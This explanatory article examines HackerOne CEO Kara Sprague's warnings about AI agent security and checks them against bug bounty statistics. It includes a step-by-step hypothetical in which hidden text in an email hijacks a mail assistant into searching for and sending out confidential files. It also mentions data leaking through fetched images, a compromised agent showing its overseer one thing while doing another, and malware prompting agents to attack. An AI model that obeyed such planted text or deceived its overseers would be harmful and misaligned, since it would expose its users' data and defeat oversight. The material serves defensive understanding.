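# Kara Sprague on the security risks of AI agents

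## Who is Kara Sprague, and how can an AI agent be attacked?

Kara Sprague is a technology executive who since 4 November 2024 has run HackerOne, a company that finds security flaws in other organisations' systems. Since 2025 she has warned that AI agents give attackers new ways into organisations. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through connected tools, such as a mailbox or a database, with little or no human approval of each step.

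WeAreDevelopers' profile *Kara Sprague* lists Sprague's bachelor's and master's degrees in electrical engineering and computer science, and a further master's in technology and public policy, all from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She held engineering jobs at Oracle and Hewlett-Packard and leadership posts at the consultancy McKinsey. She then became chief product officer at F5, which sells products for running and protecting applications. Her product business there had annual revenue of $1.3 billion, according to HackerOne's announcement of her appointment.

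HackerOne gives its customers access to outside security researchers, also called ethical hackers, who look for flaws in a system with its owner's permission. One of its products is the bug bounty, a programme that pays researchers for each valid flaw they report. It also sells penetration tests (attacks on a system within an agreed scope), code audits and AI red teaming, which means testing an AI system by attacking it as an adversary would. Its customers include the US Department of Defense, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and PayPal. When Sprague was appointed, HackerOne said its penetration-testing and AI red-teaming business had grown 200% in the past year, but did not give separate figures for the two.

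Sprague therefore sells a remedy for the risk she describes. Much of the published writing on agent security comes from firms that also sell such remedies. At least the basic mechanism of the attacks is simple enough to understand without relying on vendors' claims.

### From chatbot to agent

With a plain chatbot, a person types a question, the model returns text, and the person decides what to do with it. An agent runs in a loop. Software around the model, often called the harness, gives it a goal and a list of tools. The model produces a request to use one, and the harness runs the tool and sends the result back to the model as more text. This repeats until the task ends.

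The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, concedes in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the term "AI agent" has no settled definition. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, instead lays out a progression from consumer chatbots to company chatbots that look up internal documents, then to single agents with planning, memory and tools, and then to groups of agents that hand work to one another.

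The loop enlarges the attack surface (all the points at which an attacker can try to influence or enter a system) in two ways. The agent can act on a bad output, for example by deleting a record or sending an email, before anyone has read it. Every tool result also adds new text to the model's input, some of it written by strangers.

### Why a model confuses instructions with data

Older software can keep commands and data apart. A programmer writes a database query with a blank for the customer's name, and the database treats whatever the customer types there as a name, even if it looks like a command. Language models have no equivalent, as the AI-testing vendor Respan (2026) explains. The operator's standing instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and tool results all reach the model as one stream of tokens (word fragments), and nothing enforces a boundary between them. Red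 Hat's *Beyond guardrails* credits the engineer Morgan Foster with the point that the model cannot tell its boss's instructions from a malicious outsider's.

Prompt injection exploits this with text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places it in material the model reads while working, such as an email, web page or document.

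Developers train models to resist these attacks. Some teach an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions outweigh text from third parties. Red Hat describes Instructional Segment Embedding, which tries to teach a model to distinguish four categories of text: system instructions, user instructions, data and output. Such training can make an attack less likely to work, but it does not give the model the hard separation that a database has, and an attacker who can send a hundred emails needs only one to succeed.

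Guardrails have a similar weakness. A guardrail is a filter or rule that inspects a model's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks harmful. Many guardrails are models trained on known attacks, and they catch only some attempts. In mid-2025, SecurityWeek's *The Wild West of Agentic AI* concluded that no guardrail could guarantee protection against malicious prompt injection. This was apparently still true a year later. HackerDNA, a training company, writes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, its guide to the best-known list of security flaws in language models, that according to the list's own guidance, no reliable means of prevention exists.

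### An email assistant, step by step

Suppose a purchasing manager uses an agent to summarise her incoming mail. The agent has tools to read her inbox, to search company files so that a summary can mention the contract a supplier is writing about, and to send mail, which is how it delivers the summary to her. The job requires only the 20 contracts she handles, but the developer, in a hurry, connected the search tool through a general account that can open 50,000 files.

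One morning 40 messages arrive, and 39 of them are ordinary. The other looks like a price update from a new supplier, but it also contains text, hidden from the manager, that asks the agent to send confidential documents to an outside address.

1. The agent reads the fortieth message, and the hidden passage joins the manager's request in the text the model is working from. This is the indirect prompt injection. The attacker has stolen no password and broken into nothing.
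2. The model takes the passage for part of its task and requests a file search. The search tool works exactly as its developer intended and returns, say, 300 confidential files out of the 50,000. This is tool misuse: an agent using a legitimate tool for a harmful action.
3. The model requests the mail tool and sends the contents of those files to the attacker. This is tool misuse again, and nobody has approved the message.
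4. The agent completes the summary. The manager sees 40 tidy entries and has no particular reason to suspect anything.

The agent in the example had excessive agency, meaning more permissions, tools or freedom to act than its task required, before the email arrived. Sprague usually uses the term for what others call excessive permissions, but the definition that most of the field cites is wider. That definition comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives three root causes, and the example has all of them. The mail tool can write to anyone, although the job involves one recipient (excessive functionality). The search account can open 49,980 files that the job does not need (excessive permissions). No human checks messages before they go out (excessive autonomy).

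None of this requires an attacker. OWASP also counts ordinary model error as a trigger, so the same agent could mail the wrong contract to the wrong person by mistake.

A similar attack was possible in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. SecurityWeek reported in June 2025 that the research group Aim Labs had found the flaw, called EchoLeak. An attacker could send an email containing disguised instructions, and the target did not have to open it. If Copilot later drew on that email while helping its user, the instructions could make it gather sensitive data and send it out. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and the security vendor Fidelis Security notes that no evidence has emerged of attackers using it before the fix. EchoLeak is good evidence that the mechanism works in a mainstream product, but we can infer little from it about how often criminals succeed with it.

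### Removing one condition at a time

The theft in the example requires an agent that reads untrusted content, can access private data, and can communicate externally. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta", and the Frontier Model Forum relays a proposal that no agent should have all three at once. Removing any one blocks the attack as described, but the harm that remains possible varies considerably from case to case.

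The manager can limit untrusted input by letting the agent read only mail from approved senders, who wrote 25 of the 40 messages. The attacker's message then never reaches the model. But the agent can still read the 50,000 files and use the mail tool, so an attacker who takes over an approved supplier's mailbox can attack it as before. Some of the stored files may also contain text from outsiders. The manager loses summaries of the other 15 messages, including every approach from a new supplier, which are a fair part of why she wanted the agent.

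Limiting the search account to the 20 files the job needs, instead of 50,000, reduces what an attacker could steal. It does not remove the private-data condition, because those 20 contracts could still be stolen. Removing file search altogether is not enough either, because the inbox is also private and the agent could send the other 39 messages to the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's example involves only an inbox. Removing the condition would require the agent to process each outside message without access to other mail or files. A hijacked agent would then have nothing worth stealing, but it could still send mail from a trusted address, such as a false payment request to a colleague.

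If the agent loses the power to send mail and only shows its summary on the manager's screen, the hidden passage can still set off a search through 50,000 files, but the results have no obvious way out. Less obvious routes need closing too. The security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) points to programs that automatically fetch outside images or links named in a model's output, since the request for an image can carry data to whoever runs the server. Even with those routes closed, the attacker can corrupt the summary. It might omit a complaint, or present a supplier's "new bank details" as confirmed, and the manager might act on it.

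The three-part test covers only data theft. If the search tool could also delete files, a hidden instruction could make it destroy records without any private data leaving the company, and removing the ability to send data would not prevent this.

A simpler fix in this case is to have the mail server refuse any recipient except the manager, the only person the agent needs to write to. The server applies that rule whatever the model has read, whereas a filter has to estimate whether text looks hostile. An agent that answers letters from the public could not work under such a rule. As an alternative, OWASP suggests having the user review each draft and press "send" herself. This helps if she reads the drafts, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through approvals without looking. Yoav Landman, chief technology officer of the software company JFrog, told SecurityWeek that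 a compromised agent may also show its overseer one thing while doing another.

### How OWASP classifies these flaws

OWASP keeps two lists. The current Top 10 for language-model applications is the 2026 edition, dated 3 August (OWASP, 2026). The Top 10 for agentic applications is labelled "for 2026" but was released on 9 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). According to Invicti, the first list covers a model that is a component of an application, and the second covers a model that acts, with tools, memory and downstream consequences. An email assistant falls under both. The categories apply to the example roughly as follows.

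| Part of the example | Language-model list (2026) | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden passage redirects the agent | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack |
| Agent uses search and mail tools for theft | LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| Search account opens 50,000 files | LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| Confidential files reach the attacker | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | No separate entry; a result of ASI01 and ASI02 |
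| Manager acts on a false summary | LLM07 Misinformation | ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |

The overlap is at least partly deliberate. Fidelis Security reports that OWASP treats tool misuse as the agentic evolution of excessive agency. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites a known incident or demonstrated exploit for most of its entries, and gives EchoLeak as its example of goal hijack. The numbering in older documents can be confusing, because LLM06 was excessive agency in the 2025 edition of the LLM list and is now unbounded consumption, which means running up a victim's computing costs.

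OWASP based its 2026 language-model ranking mostly on opinion, giving three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and, for the first time, a quarter to a record of incidents. According to Invicti, that record held 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Both the vote and the record supported excessive agency's rise from sixth place to third. Prompt injection stayed first because of the vote. It would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

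OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight prompt injection so hard that few clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the counts cannot confirm it, because they would look much the same if attackers rarely tried prompt injection or if companies kept quiet about successful attacks on their internal agents. Companies with products to sell also sponsor OWASP's project. F5, Sprague's former employer, was one of four new sponsors that OWASP (2026) announced in September.

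## What does Sprague warn of, and do the figures support her?

Sprague warns that attackers can turn a company's own AI agents against it, as the hidden passage did to the email assistant. She also warns that attackers use AI, and increasingly agents, to break into all kinds of systems. She usually makes these claims together, but they need different evidence. A rise in the flaws that researchers find in AI products is evidence of how exposed a company's agents are, but hardly any evidence of how well criminals use AI.

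### Her warnings from 2025 to 2026

Sprague discusses agents only briefly in CRN's *HackerOne CEO*, a 2025 interview. She said that managing the identities of several agents working together was "going to be a big challenge to solve". The difficulty is knowing which agent is making a request and on whose authority. In the email example, the search tool used a general account, so a log of file searches might show that account but not the agent or the manager it was working for. Her larger concerns in the interview were AI-generated code, which she said introduced more vulnerabilities than human code, and criminals already using AI to scale up their operations.

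Sprague's main text on agents, *AI Autonomy Demands a New Security Playbook*, followed in CPO Magazine in November 2025. In it she argued that systems which make decisions and carry out tasks independently bring "risks unlike any seen before". She named prompt injection, excessive agency and data leakage, and wrote that they let adversaries manipulate an AI system's behaviour, sometimes without touching critical infrastructure. That fits the email example, where the attacker did not break into any system. The three risks are parts of an attack rather than separate attacks. In the example, prompt injection gave the attacker access, excessive agency determined how much the attacker could reach, and data leakage was the result.

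In the article, Sprague also warned of AI-powered exploits that "scale faster than defenders can respond", so attackers' use of AI was already a large part of her message. The article describes no actual attack on an agent. As evidence of growing danger, she cited a 210% rise in valid AI-related reports to HackerOne and noted that most security leaders had become more worried about AI.

In March 2026, at the large security conference RSAC, Sprague said that the attack surface had expanded very fast in six months while the cost of an attack had fallen, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bringing the cyber community into the battle against agentic insecurity* (2026). She added that employees required to use AI tools they did not understand were becoming "huge sources of data leakage". Unlike the leak in her November article, this kind needs no attacker, since an employee can cause it by pasting a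 contract into a chatbot. *The 3 Things 43,000 Security Pros at RSAC 2026 Agreed On* (Sprogis, 2026) quotes her as saying of the conference that the industry was converging on "autonomous attackers, agentic defenses, and unified platforms". HackerOne sells a platform with agentic testing, so part of that forecast describes her company's own products.

The fullest version of her argument dates from May 2026. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, she gave three premises:

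1. The attack surface is growing, because companies are deploying more AI systems and because AI helps them produce software faster.
2. That surface is also weaker. Security for AI deployments is immature, and AI-generated code still tends to be less secure than human code.
3. Attackers are getting more capable, because they quickly adopt frontier models, the most advanced AI systems.

She concluded that defence is behind and will take time to catch up. Each of her premises would raise the risk on its own, so the argument doesn't depend on any one of them. But agents are a fairly small part of it, because much of the first two premises is about ordinary software that AI helped to write, and the third is about attackers. Martin Harrysson, the McKinsey partner who interviewed her, asked whether the risk had jumped or existing trends had sped up. She called it an acceleration, but said one thing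 felt new. Since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in early April, she had seen a "step change" in cyber capabilities. She said models could now chain several vulnerabilities into a working exploit, which put serious attacks within reach of unsophisticated people.

By the summer she was writing mostly about using AI to find flaws. In July, Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, noted that attackers run the same AI tools as defenders, and mentioned only in passing that the attack surface grows with every AI system deployed. She also raised a new worry, that if a whole industry relies on the same few models to write and check its code, it shares their blind spots, and capable attackers will look for them. In September, Sprague (2026), in *AI floods security teams with findings*, discussed the volume of flaws that AI finds.

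Sprague's emphasis moved gradually from agents as targets towards AI as an attacker's tool, though she had already discussed criminals using AI in her 2025 interview. Prompt injection and excessive agency, central to her account of attacks on agents in November 2025, are both absent from the McKinsey interview. The occasion partly explains this, since an article defending bug bounties will focus on finding bugs. The technology had also changed. In the year to June 2025, autonomous testing agents, or "hackbots", sent HackerOne more than 1,100 reports, and nearly half were valid. But 78% of the valid ones concerned cross-site scripting, a common website flaw, according to Williams's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*. Agents that mostly found one routine flaw were much less worrying than the models Sprague described a year later.

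### HackerOne's 2025 figures, programme by programme

The 210% figure comes from HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), which covers 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025 and compares it with the year before. The data include every customer programme active in that period and count only valid reports, meaning those where someone has checked the flaw and accepted it as real. About 65% of the increase concerned security, such as prompt injection or exposed endpoints. The other 35% concerned what HackerOne calls AI safety, including ethical misuse and the integrity of outputs, so that part of the rise has little to do with break-ins.

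Valid prompt injection reports rose 540%, but the number of programmes covering AI also rose, by 270%, from an implied 300 or so to 1,121. More programmes mean more places to find flaws, so it makes sense to look at reports per programme. Reports grew to 6.4 times the previous year's number and programmes to 3.7 times, so prompt injection reports per programme rose about 73%. The same calculation gives quite different results for other categories.

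| Valid reports, 2025 against 2024 | Total change | Change per programme |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | +540% | about +73% |
| Excessive agency | probably +233% | about −10% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | +152% | about −32% |
| All AI reports | +210% | about −16% |

The figure for excessive agency is the least certain, because it appears only in a HackerOne chart that uses an older edition of OWASP's list. If it is correct, prompt injection is the only one of the three threats Sprague named in CPO Magazine that grew faster than the number of programmes. This comparison takes sensitive information disclosure as the nearest match for data leakage.

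The division is rough and has one fairly serious problem. HackerOne counted a programme if it had AI in scope *or* had received a valid AI report, so a single report was enough to add a programme to the count. A few hundred new programmes with one report each would lower the average, even if researchers were finding more flaws than before in the established ones. The press release, HackerOne (2025), omits the second condition and describes all 1,121 as programmes that "included AI in scope".

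Sprague's own wording adds some doubt about the 270%. In the press release she said that enterprises had expanded AI security initiatives at "nearly three times last year's pace", which sounds more like 2.7 times than 3.7. HackerOne prints 270% as an increase throughout, so 3.7 is the better reading, but if 2.7 is correct, AI reports per programme rose about 15% instead of falling. She has also been inconsistent about prompt injection. In Unite.AI, a technology publication, she put the rise at "more than half", which is an odd way to describe 540% and may be a slip.

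Most or all of the 210% increase could have come from companies opening more AI products to testing, so it doesn't show that the typical AI product became three times as flawed.

### Why a count of reports is not a count of attacks

A valid report records that a researcher, working with permission, found a real flaw. It doesn't show that any criminal knew of the flaw or used it. The number of reports also depends on how many researchers are looking and what they expect to earn.

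In HackerOne's survey of 1,825 researchers, the share who focus on AI systems rose from 9% to 19%, and 82% said they were developing skills in prompt injection. Total rewards for valid AI reports rose 339%, faster than the number of reports, so the average payment per report rose by about 42%. HackerOne also has evidence that the size of bounties affects how many valid reports it receives. In 68 cases where a programme cut its bounties by at least 20%, valid reports fell by an average of 22% between the 12 weeks before the cut and the 12 weeks after, although the software had presumably not become that much safer.

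HackerOne nonetheless treats growth in reports as growth in attacks. Its press release cites the 540% figure to call prompt injection "the fastest-growing threat in AI security". Sprague's colleagues Singh and Bozdemir cite the same figure in *From Guardrails to Proof*, where they call it the fastest-growing "attack vector in production AI systems". The data do support the more modest claim that outsiders keep finding exploitable prompt injection flaws in real companies' products. Those flaws are a risk whether or not criminals have exploited them yet.

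Survey data cover attacks more directly but are hard to interpret. Singh and Bozdemir report that 40% of organisations have experienced prompt injection, jailbreaks (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) or guardrail bypasses. That figure combines incidents as different as making a chatbot swear and stealing the contents of a file store. IBM's 2025 research on data breaches, which HackerOne cites in its own report, gives a much lower figure, with 13% of organisations having had an AI-related security incident. Of those, 97% lacked proper AI access controls. This is consistent with Sprague's concern about excessive permissions, but without the rate among organisations that had no incident, it is impossible to tell how much the missing controls mattered.

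A survey that HackerOne (2026) released in March has a similar omission. Its headline finding is that 89% of organisations that lack testing report more frequent AI-related attacks, which means little without the matching figure for organisations that do test. HackerOne also reports a 28-point "AI Security Gap", which is the 94% of respondents who run more AI systems than a year ago minus the 66% who formally test at least 61% of their systems. Those percentages come from different questions, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure how many systems go untested.

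### What the 2026 report adds

HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026 and puts the growth in valid AI reports at 222% over two years. That figure includes the earlier year's 210% rise. If HackerOne received 100 valid AI reports in the starting year, it would receive 310 the next year and 322 the year after. Growth in the latest year would then be only about 4%.

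That calculation works only if both editions start from the same year and count the same things, and they probably don't. Sprague told Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that the number of programmes with AI in scope had doubled in two years. On the 2025 definition, it had already reached 3.7 times its starting level after one year. If the definitions matched, the count would have fallen from 1,121 to about 600 while companies were deploying more AI than ever. It is much more likely that the new figure leaves out programmes that received an AI report without listing AI in their scope.

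The flaw categories also changed. The 2026 highlights are system prompt leakage (extracting the operator's standing instructions), up 557%; misinformation, up 455%; and improper output handling, up 264%. The first two names do not appear in the 2025 chart. HackerOne may have changed which reports it counts as AI reports at the same time, so the 4% could be much too high or much too low.

The highlights give no growth figure for prompt injection. If reports of it had risen by 540% for another year, it would have the second-largest increase in the highlights. Reports may have fallen. HackerOne may also now file some of them under system prompt leakage, since prompt injection is a common way to extract a system prompt.

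The new figures imply that AI reports per programme rose by about 61% over two years (3.22 / 2 = 1.61), while the 2025 figures implied a 16% fall over one year. Most of that difference could come from which programmes were counted, so HackerOne's published figures don't show whether the average AI programme is producing more flaws or fewer.

### Evidence of attacks on agents

Dave Gerry, chief executive of HackerOne's competitor Bugcrowd, made a prediction similar to Sprague's at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026: "you're going to start to see agents getting hacked, not people". Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* reports that he expected this to become the leading attack vector because companies have given agents access to "the crown jewels". His reasoning is close to Sprague's, but he also runs a similar business, and he was making a forecast. Axios pointed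 out that in many of the known cases, agents acted in unintended ways without having been hacked.

Her concern about agent identity has somewhat better support, though it is indirect. Axios reports that identity-based attacks made up 60% of the incidents Cisco responded to in 2024. Attackers already favour stolen or misused accounts, and an agent with broad access gives them another account to misuse.

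The most useful outside figure on prompt injection comes from Check Point Research, a security vendor that monitors live traffic. Its *AI Security Report 2026* found that detections of longer malicious payloads rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Check Point reads this as a sign of more indirect prompt injection, since text planted in a document or web page tends to be longer than what an attacker types into a chat. The figure is closer to a count of attacks than anything in HackerOne's data, but it covers only three months, and it counts attempts, whether or not an agent obeyed. The same research found that high-risk prompts rose from 2% to 4%, which fits Sprague's remark about employees leaking data.

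At least one account also describes malicious software recruiting agents. Ahmad Nassri, chief technology officer of the security vendor Socket, told SiliconANGLE about Shai-Hulud, an attack hidden in a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. He said it posed as a security manager and looked for agents on the victim's machine that it could prompt to help with penetration testing. An agent used this way is both a target and an attacker. But the package had to be on the machine already, so the agent worsened an existing break-in rather than causing it.

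The OWASP incident record supported a higher rank for excessive agency but not first place for prompt injection. In HackerOne's 2025 data, by contrast, prompt injection grew fastest, while excessive agency roughly kept pace with the number of programmes. Researchers may find prompt injection easier to demonstrate, whereas excessive permissions do damage even when nobody attacks. David Stuart of the data-security vendor Sentra makes a related objection in Sprogis's conference report, arguing that AI "does not create new risk" but amplifies access problems that companies already had. He seems right about the 50,000 files that the email assistant could open, but he understates how new it is for an attacker to take control through a sentence in an email.

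### Evidence of attacks by agents

The evidence that attackers are getting faster is stronger. Sandra Joyce of Google said at RSAC that the time between an attacker's first access and the hand-off to others had fallen from eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google also found exploitations had grown by almost 100%. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, and ordinary automation could explain some of the speed. Axios mentions a more direct demonstration, OpenAI's 2026 disclosure that its own agentic system had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No criminal was behind that attack, but it shows what an agent can do to a real company.

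HackerOne's totals are less clear on this than Sprague suggested. She told McKinsey that vulnerability reports had risen 76% year on year and that the share which proved valid had held steady. Valid reports should then also have risen by about 76%, but over the full year to June 2026 they rose only about 9%, from 84,900 to 92,194. Her claims and the totals can both be right if the surge began shortly before she spoke, or if many of the new reports had not yet been assessed in June.

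In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that AI-assisted attacks were faster but not novel, CyberScoop reported. This agrees with Sprague's description of existing trends accelerating. It has no bearing on her claim that autonomous systems bring unprecedented risks, because the agency was describing attackers' use of AI, not the hijacking of a company's own agents.

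## What does she say organisations and vendors should do?

Most of Sprague's advice is about finding and fixing flaws before attackers can use them. In her November 2025 article for CPO Magazine, she set out three imperatives. The first is to use AI agents in defence, because detection and response must run at "machine speed". She expects teams of agents to sift raw alerts and pass on problems they have already checked and ranked. The second is to keep humans in the loop, because people can connect a flaw to its effect on the business. The third is to use a wide range of outside researchers, through bug bounties, penetration tests and disclosure programmes, because they find flaws that an internal team would miss. HackerOne sells services in all three areas.

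Two months earlier, Sprague had been a sponsored guest on the podcast *Defense in Depth*. Spark (2025), its producer and co-host, listed four subjects for the episode: shadow AI (AI tools that staff use without approval) as a control problem, identity for autonomous agents, "when process meets momentum", and channelling AI use instead of blocking it.

### Can people stay in the loop?

In the email example, a human in the loop would be the manager approving each message before the agent sends it. Sprague uses the term more loosely, to mean experts who guide and refine the agents that defend a company. Most objections are to the stricter version, in which a person must approve each action.

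Companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026). If a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 50 actions a day, and a person spends ten seconds approving each action, the 50,000 approvals would take about 139 hours, a full working day for 17 people. Ten seconds is also too short for a careful review. SiliconANGLE (2026) calls humans in the loop "woefully insufficient" for governing agents. The Frontier Model Forum still treats human oversight as a core safeguard, but accepts that reviewing every output is impractical when many agents work in parallel and influence one another.

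Defenders also have little time. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes Google Cloud's chief operating officer as saying that a human in many defence processes is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack". Sprague's first imperative implies much the same, because a defence that waits for a person does not run at machine speed. Her first two imperatives therefore conflict unless someone decides which actions must wait for a person.

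The usual compromise is to ask for approval only when an action is risky or irreversible. Security leaders at the Black Hat conference favoured this, according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026). If 1% of the actions in the example above qualified, one person could approve them in under an hour and a half. But somebody has to classify the actions first, and an attacker could do a lot with actions that look harmless, such as a file search. Sprague makes a similar distinction for software repairs. She told McKinsey that AI can reliably propose fixes in new projects, but that complex older systems need expert oversight. She gives no such rule for agents like the email assistant.

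HackerOne lets AI agents make some of its own decisions without a person. Lee (2026), the company's vice-president of operations, writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that agents now process close to half of incoming reports, automatically closing spam, duplicates and other clear-cut cases. A person reviews the decision if the researcher comments. At Elastic, a search-software company that runs its bug bounty through HackerOne, a person makes every final decision because its engineers "aren't comfortable" letting AI close reports on its own, as they explain in *Agents vs. agents*. HackerOne's choice seems reasonable for clear-cut cases because staff can reverse a closure, unlike a theft of files, but it relies on researchers to notice mistakes and object.

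### Faster repairs, longer queues

During 2026 Sprague's advice shifted towards fixing flaws. In March she argued for moving from finding flaws to proving that attackers can exploit them and then fixing them, according to Techstrong TV's *The AI Bug Bounty Reality* (2026). In May she told McKinsey that the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation had fallen from over two years in 2018 to less than a day.

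She recommends checking and repairing flaws faster, reducing handoffs, and ranking flaws by context. Handling a flaw typically involves finding it, filing a ticket, confirming it, ranking it and patching it. A queue can form at each handoff, so she suggests that security and engineering teams share data and priorities. Ranking by context matters because a standard severity score is the same wherever the flaw occurs, while the actual risk depends on whether the system is exposed to the internet, what data it handles and what controls surround it. A flaw in the email assistant's search tool is much worse if the tool can open 50,000 files than if it can open 20.

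The backlog figures in HackerOne (2026) suggest a repair problem. Customers resolved critical flaws 61% faster than two years earlier, and average resolution time across all severities fell from 135 days to 62. Yet open valid reports rose 131% and open critical ones 123%. Sprague says this happened because finding flaws sped up even more than fixing them.

That is probably only part of the explanation. When reports arrive at a steady rate, the number open equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the average number of days each stays open. Valid reports rose only about 9% in the latest year, so cutting the average time by more than half should have shrunk the queue considerably, but the queue more than doubled. One likely reason is that an average resolution time can include only resolved reports. A company that fixes easy flaws within a week and ignores the hard ones for two years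 will report a good average and a growing backlog. A late surge may also have contributed, since Lee dates the start of AI-driven volume to February 2026 and many of those reports could still have been open in June.

Sprague gave yet another figure in July, writing that teams had cut the repair time for critical flaws by roughly 70% in the past year. If both that figure and the 61% cut over two years are right and use the same measure, repair times must have risen by about 30% in the first year.

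She also says the bottleneck comes before the repair, in confirming, judging and routing each flaw. Security leaders told HackerOne that validating a critical finding takes 30 hours on average. That is about 2% of the 62-day average wait for all flaws, though presumably a larger share for critical ones, which companies tend to fix first. Faster validation alone, which HackerOne sells, would probably not shorten the wait by much, but better routing and ranking might.

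### Worthless reports

Inviting outside researchers has a drawback, since anyone with an AI tool can now produce a plausible report. In May, Sprague told McKinsey that the 76% rise in reports was not just "AI slop", because the share of valid reports had held steady. The Financial Times put that share at about 25%, according to a summary by AI Directory. In July, she conceded that low-quality submissions "climb fast" and were overwhelming some programmes.

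Both statements can be true. If a quarter of reports are valid, someone must reject 75 out of every 100. If the number of reports then rises by 76% and the valid share stays the same, someone must reject 132.

Individual programmes can also do much worse than the average. Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and says the proportion of useful reports fell. A senior engineer takes 30 to 60 minutes to check a report, so Elastic built an AI system that does it for about $2. The system receives only reports that HackerOne's own AI has let through, and it still rejects roughly 70% of them at the first stage. It agreed with human engineers on 85% of 764 past reports, though high agreement is easier to reach because engineers reject most reports. In an earlier test on 300 reports, humans had rejected about a third of those the system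 accepted.

The best-documented case is curl, a free file-transfer tool. *The pressure*, a post on founder Daniel Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, estimates that curl has thirty billion installations. Its bug bounty, run through HackerOne from 2019, led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities then fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025. Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 and moved reporting to GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to his blog, HackerOne's data showed that curl had more noise than comparable open-source programmes, so it was an extreme case.

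curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, without the reward money, though people often cite its departure as proof that AI ruined bug bounties. By April worthless reports had stopped being a problem, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The share of reports that were confirmed was back to 15–16%, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Removing the money may have helped, and better models probably did too, since maintainers of many other projects told him they saw the same trend. curl's problem now is too many good reports. His blog describes twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting a single release, and a wife worried about her husband's working hours. This supports Sprague's claim that repair is now the constraint, but it also means that having more people report bugs can make matters worse for a small team.

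HackerOne responded to the flood by changing its triage, or how it checks and sorts reports. It now prioritises researchers with a record of valid, reproducible and original findings, and Sprague admits that everyone else waits longer. She says the system is fair only if newcomers can rise quickly and researchers can see and rebuild their standing. Some customers have gone further. The software project Node.js set a minimum score on Signal, HackerOne's measure of a researcher's record, after receiving more than 30 reports in about a month. Since February, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), researchers with no score cannot submit reports to the project through HackerOne. They have to contact it on Slack instead, which presumably doesn't raise their score. Lee reported in November that the signal-to-noise ratio was improving across the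 platform, but gave no figure.

The rewards are also uneven. Sprague says researchers earned more than $47 million in the first half of 2026, up over 25%. But HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people who find flaws in open-source software and had funded curl's rewards. Blizine (2026) reports that the programme's payment for a high-severity flaw had dropped from $4,429 to $1,009. Companies that pay for their own programmes may get more research while the free software they depend on gets less, at least from people who need the money.

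### Who should check an AI's work?

Sprague's most careful argument is in her July article, where she defends independent review. It has four steps.

1. Whoever checks a piece of work should not be whoever did it.
2. A model that writes code and then reviews it breaks this rule. It tends to agree with itself, so the flaws it missed as author stay missed.
3. An industry that relies on a few models shares their blind spots in the same way.
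4. Review must therefore come from "a different model, a different method or a different mind".

The strength of this argument depends on how much the reviewers' blind spots overlap. Suppose code has 1,000 flaws and the first reviewer misses 100. A second reviewer who also misses one in ten, but for unrelated reasons, would leave about 10 flaws undetected, while one with identical blind spots would leave all 100. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between, and Sprague doesn't estimate where.

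Elastic's system suggests that a model can catch some of its own mistakes. One Claude model analyses a report, then a separate Claude review scores the report before seeing the first analysis. In testing, Elastic found that the second pass caught errors in roughly 15% of cases. These were errors in judging reports, which may differ from errors in writing code, and the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes both passes made. Still, if Sprague means that self-review is useless, Elastic's result suggests that the second step of her argument is too strong.

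Duplicate reports are some evidence for the third step. A post on daniel.haxx.se describes very detailed duplicates that people could not have produced without AI, and Lee says that several researchers often run AI scanners over the same open-source code. Tools that find the same flaws probably also miss some of the same ones. This weakens Sprague's case for the crowd too. She told McKinsey that nearly 90% of HackerOne's researchers use frontier models, and thousands of people using a few similar tools are less varied than a crowd of that size would otherwise be.

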